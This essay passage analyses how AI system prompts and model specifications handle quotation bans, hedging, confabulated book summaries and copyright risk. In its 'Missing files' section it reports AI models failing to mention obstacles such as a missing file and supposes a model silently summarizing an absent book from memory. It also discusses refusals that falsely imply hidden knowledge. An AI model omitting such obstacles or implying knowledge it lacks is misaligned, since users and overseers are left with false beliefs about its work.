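The rule on dates is a clear instruction to abstain, but it depends on dates, which models often get wrong. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 was unreliable about the publication years of even highly cited papers. A model that is confident in a wrong date won't treat it as uncertain, and a user cannot correct it even with a title page from 1924.

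In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) doubts that the timing of the ban was a coincidence. Anthropic added it within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing the company for training on databases of lyrics. If he is right, the ban exists for legal reasons, and any reduction in false quotations is a side effect.

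The prompts for Opus 5 contain a rule against answering from memory that is meant to prevent errors. Since October 30, Anthropic has told Claude to find the product's label when a user asks how much of an over-the-counter medicine to give a child, and not to give a number from memory if it can't find the label. A similar rule for books would let an assistant quote only from text it had in front of it. Anthropic had good reason to deal with medicine first, because a wrong dose can injure a child.

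Claude receives more instructions than the published prompts contain. According to Fable 5.1's replies to Willison, other blocks follow the published text, including guidelines on web search and citations. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Claude could describe in detail a tool for ending conversations that the published prompt no longer mentions. Opus 5 may therefore have a rule on book passages that outsiders can't see. The system prompts also apply only to Anthropic's own apps, so a company that builds a reading app on Claude has to write its own prompt.

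### The constitution and the Model Spec

Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so it influences Claude whichever app a person uses. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, to admit what it doesn't know, and not to create false impressions, including through technically true statements or misleading implications. Anthropic also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant. The constitution is less strict about copyright than the Fable 5.1 prompt, since it treats brief quotation as potentially legitimate and valuable.

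OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks the possible outcomes when a model is unsure. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI does not attach numbers to the ranking, but doing so shows what it implies. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4 points. If a claim has a chance p of being true, the average scores are

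stated flatly: 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

hedged: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

left out: 0

Hedging scores better than leaving a detail out when the assistant is more than 50% sure of it, and a flat statement scores better than a hedge when it is more than 75% sure. An assistant that is 95% sure that Jane Bennet falls ill should say so plainly. If it is 70% sure that she rode to Netherfield on horseback, it should add "I think". If it is 20% sure that the apothecary is called Mr. Perry, it should leave out the name. Different point values would move the two cutoffs, and if the penalties for errors are small enough, the assistant should guess even when it is unlikely to be right.

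The Model Spec also advises a model to express uncertainty when that would or should change what the user does. An assistant can use this to choose which doubts to mention when space is short. A student who wants to recall the story of *Pride and Prejudice* loses little if the summary gets a minor detail about a horse wrong, but a journalist about to print a quotation needs to know that the assistant is unsure of the words.

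### A request for key quotes

Suppose a user asks Fable 5.1 for "the key quotes from chapter 3" of *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, which is under copyright. Under the ban on passages, Claude should decline and offer a description of the chapter. This prevents false quotations from the book, because Claude doesn't quote it at all. If Rosenbaum's assistant had followed this rule, it would have declined to supply sentences from Lisa Feldman Barrett's *How Emotions Are Made*. The rule might not have stopped the assistant from inventing a remark by Kara Swisher, since a remark need not come from a book or an article. A separate rule in the prompt forbids attributing fictional quotes to public figures, but only in persuasive writing.

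The trouble is that the refusal is the same whatever the assistant knows.

| What the assistant knows about chapter 3 | "I can't reproduce passages, but I can describe the chapter" | The description |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact wording | True, and the real obstacle | Probably accurate |
| Its events but not its wording | True, but it could not have quoted the chapter anyway | Probably accurate |
| Nothing beyond the book's premise | Half false, because it can't describe the chapter either | Invented, if the assistant goes ahead |

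A user who reads this refusal will reasonably assume that the assistant has the text and is holding it back. But most books fall in the second or third row, because even models that have memorized a few famous books almost completely have memorized little of the wording of most others. In the third row, the refusal could make the invented content that follows more convincing, since it seems to come from an assistant that has read the chapter. The constitution tells Claude to avoid this kind of misleading implication. The user can't easily test the assumption by asking for just one sentence, because the rule on narrower requests produces another refusal.

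The ban also doesn't distinguish between quoting from memory and quoting from a text the user has supplied. If the user pastes in chapter 3, the assistant can copy the words instead of recalling them, and the user can search the text to check them. Illingworth's advice to ask for the exact sentence behind each claim depends on this kind of quoting, which the ban, read literally, forbids for any book. Claude may not apply the rule that way, but the published wording leaves this unclear.

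Brevity causes less trouble here than it might seem to. The following answer complies with every rule in Fable 5.1's prompt:

> I can't reproduce passages from this book, and I don't know what is in chapter 3. The book is about Johnson's campaign to help Iraqis who had worked for the United States reach safety. If you paste the chapter here, I can go through it with you.

The admission of ignorance adds nine words and stops the user from drawing the wrong conclusion from the refusal. It also makes the answer shorter overall, because the assistant doesn't describe an invented chapter.

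The conflict is sharper in a long summary of a partly known book. If a chapter summary contains twelve names and events and the model has no search tool to verify them, the rule on unverified facts would, if taken literally, require twelve notes of doubt. Under the same prompt, caveats should be brief and the main answer should make up most of the response. A single general warning would be the shortest way to obey both rules, but also the least useful to the reader. Anthropic's October 2024 prompt for Haiku 3.5 was stricter, limiting caveats to one sentence per response while still requiring warnings about obscure subjects and citations.

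An assistant can meet both demands by leaving out details it would have to guess, stating the rest plainly, and saying once what it is unsure of, for example, "I'm not sure of the uncle's name or of how the chapter ends." Anthropic also asks Fable 5.1 for a high-level summary unless the user wants an in-depth one. This helps because a model is more likely to know a book's main events than its details, so it is less likely to invent something in a shorter summary.

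### Copyright in the summary itself

Describing a book instead of quoting it can still raise copyright problems. A group of authors, including George R. R. Martin, sued OpenAI, arguing that both its use of their books and ChatGPT's output infringed their copyrights. The examples of output included a detailed summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for a sequel to one of his novels. On October 27, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the claim about output. He held that a reasonable jury could find such output substantially similar to the novels because it reproduced their plots, characters and themes.

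At this stage a judge considers only whether a claim could succeed. Stein did not decide whether the summary infringed Martin's copyright or whether it would count as fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He also set no length or level of detail above which a summary becomes unlawful.

A summary can infringe copyright. In 1993, in *Twin Peaks Productions v. Publications International*, the federal appeals court that covers New York ruled against the publisher of a guidebook that retold episodes of the television series *Twin Peaks* in detail, and rejected its fair use defense. A full account of every chapter of a novel is much closer to that guidebook than a description of the novel's premise is.

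The legal risk therefore rises with the level of detail, as does the risk of confabulation, which gives companies another reason to prefer short summaries of novels. But a detailed summary is more likely to infringe if it is accurate. An invented account of chapter 7 copies little from the real chapter, so a developer worried only about copyright would have no reason to correct it.

An assistant has more freedom to report what happened in Johnson's campaign than to retell the plot of a novel, because copyright protects an author's wording and, to some extent, the selection and arrangement of material, but not facts or ideas. Copyright law is therefore a poor explanation if an assistant refuses to describe the argument of a history book. The assistant more likely doesn't know the argument, and it should tell the user so.

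### Missing files

A user may also ask for a summary of "the attached book" when the upload has failed. All three 2026 prompts in the table tell Claude that a file may be missing even if the user's message implies it is there, and that it should check. In April 2026, the equivalent rule for Opus 4.7 mentioned only images. The rule does not specify what Claude should do if it finds no file. Telling the user seems the obvious next step, but a model that knows the book could instead write the summary from memory.

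Opus 4.7's prompt shows how this could happen. Anthropic told the model to ask a question first only if it could not answer without the missing information, and gave a missing attachment as the example. It also told the model to carry a task through to a complete answer once it had started. If the missing attachment is *Pride and Prejudice*, the model can summarize the book from memory, so neither instruction clearly requires it to stop. The user would then believe that the summary came from the attached text. That might do little harm with Austen, but with a book the model can only partly recall, the user would put too much trust in guesses about the plot. If the file was the user's own revised manuscript, the summary could describe the wrong version.

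OpenAI reported a similar problem in its own models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). On two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as the older model on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. OpenAI's Model Spec already treats deliberately withholding important information as misleading the user. The omissions may not have been deliberate, so the finding does not show that the models broke this rule, but the user is left with the same false belief. OpenAI also reported that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, made these omissions much less common. The finding did not concern book summaries, so it is still unknown how often assistants summarize a missing book from memory without saying so.

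### How closely models follow the rules

Claude follows some of its instructions very closely. Fable 5.1's prompt includes a sample conversation in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In it, Claude recognizes Sonic, declines to draw him, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the same request, Claude replied in nearly the same words and drew the axolotl. He tried this only once, and copying a sample answer is much easier than judging whether it knows chapter 3 of a book.

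Instructions to admit ignorance seem to work less well. On Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test, Fable 5.1 usually gave a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one, although the test's instructions favored admitting ignorance. Anthropic's system prompts don't apply to models used through the API, the connection for outside software, so the test doesn't measure the effect of Anthropic's own wording. Still, that wording has much the same meaning as the test's. Since Gemini 4 Carbon did far better under the test's instructions, the difference between the models must come largely from training.

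A sample conversation might still help. Fable 5.1's prompt has one about Sonic and another about the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, but none in which a user asks about a book that Claude only partly knows. Anthropic could add one in which Claude gives the book's premise, says it doesn't know the chapter the user asked about, and asks for the text. Testers could then compare Claude's answers about little-known books with and without the example.
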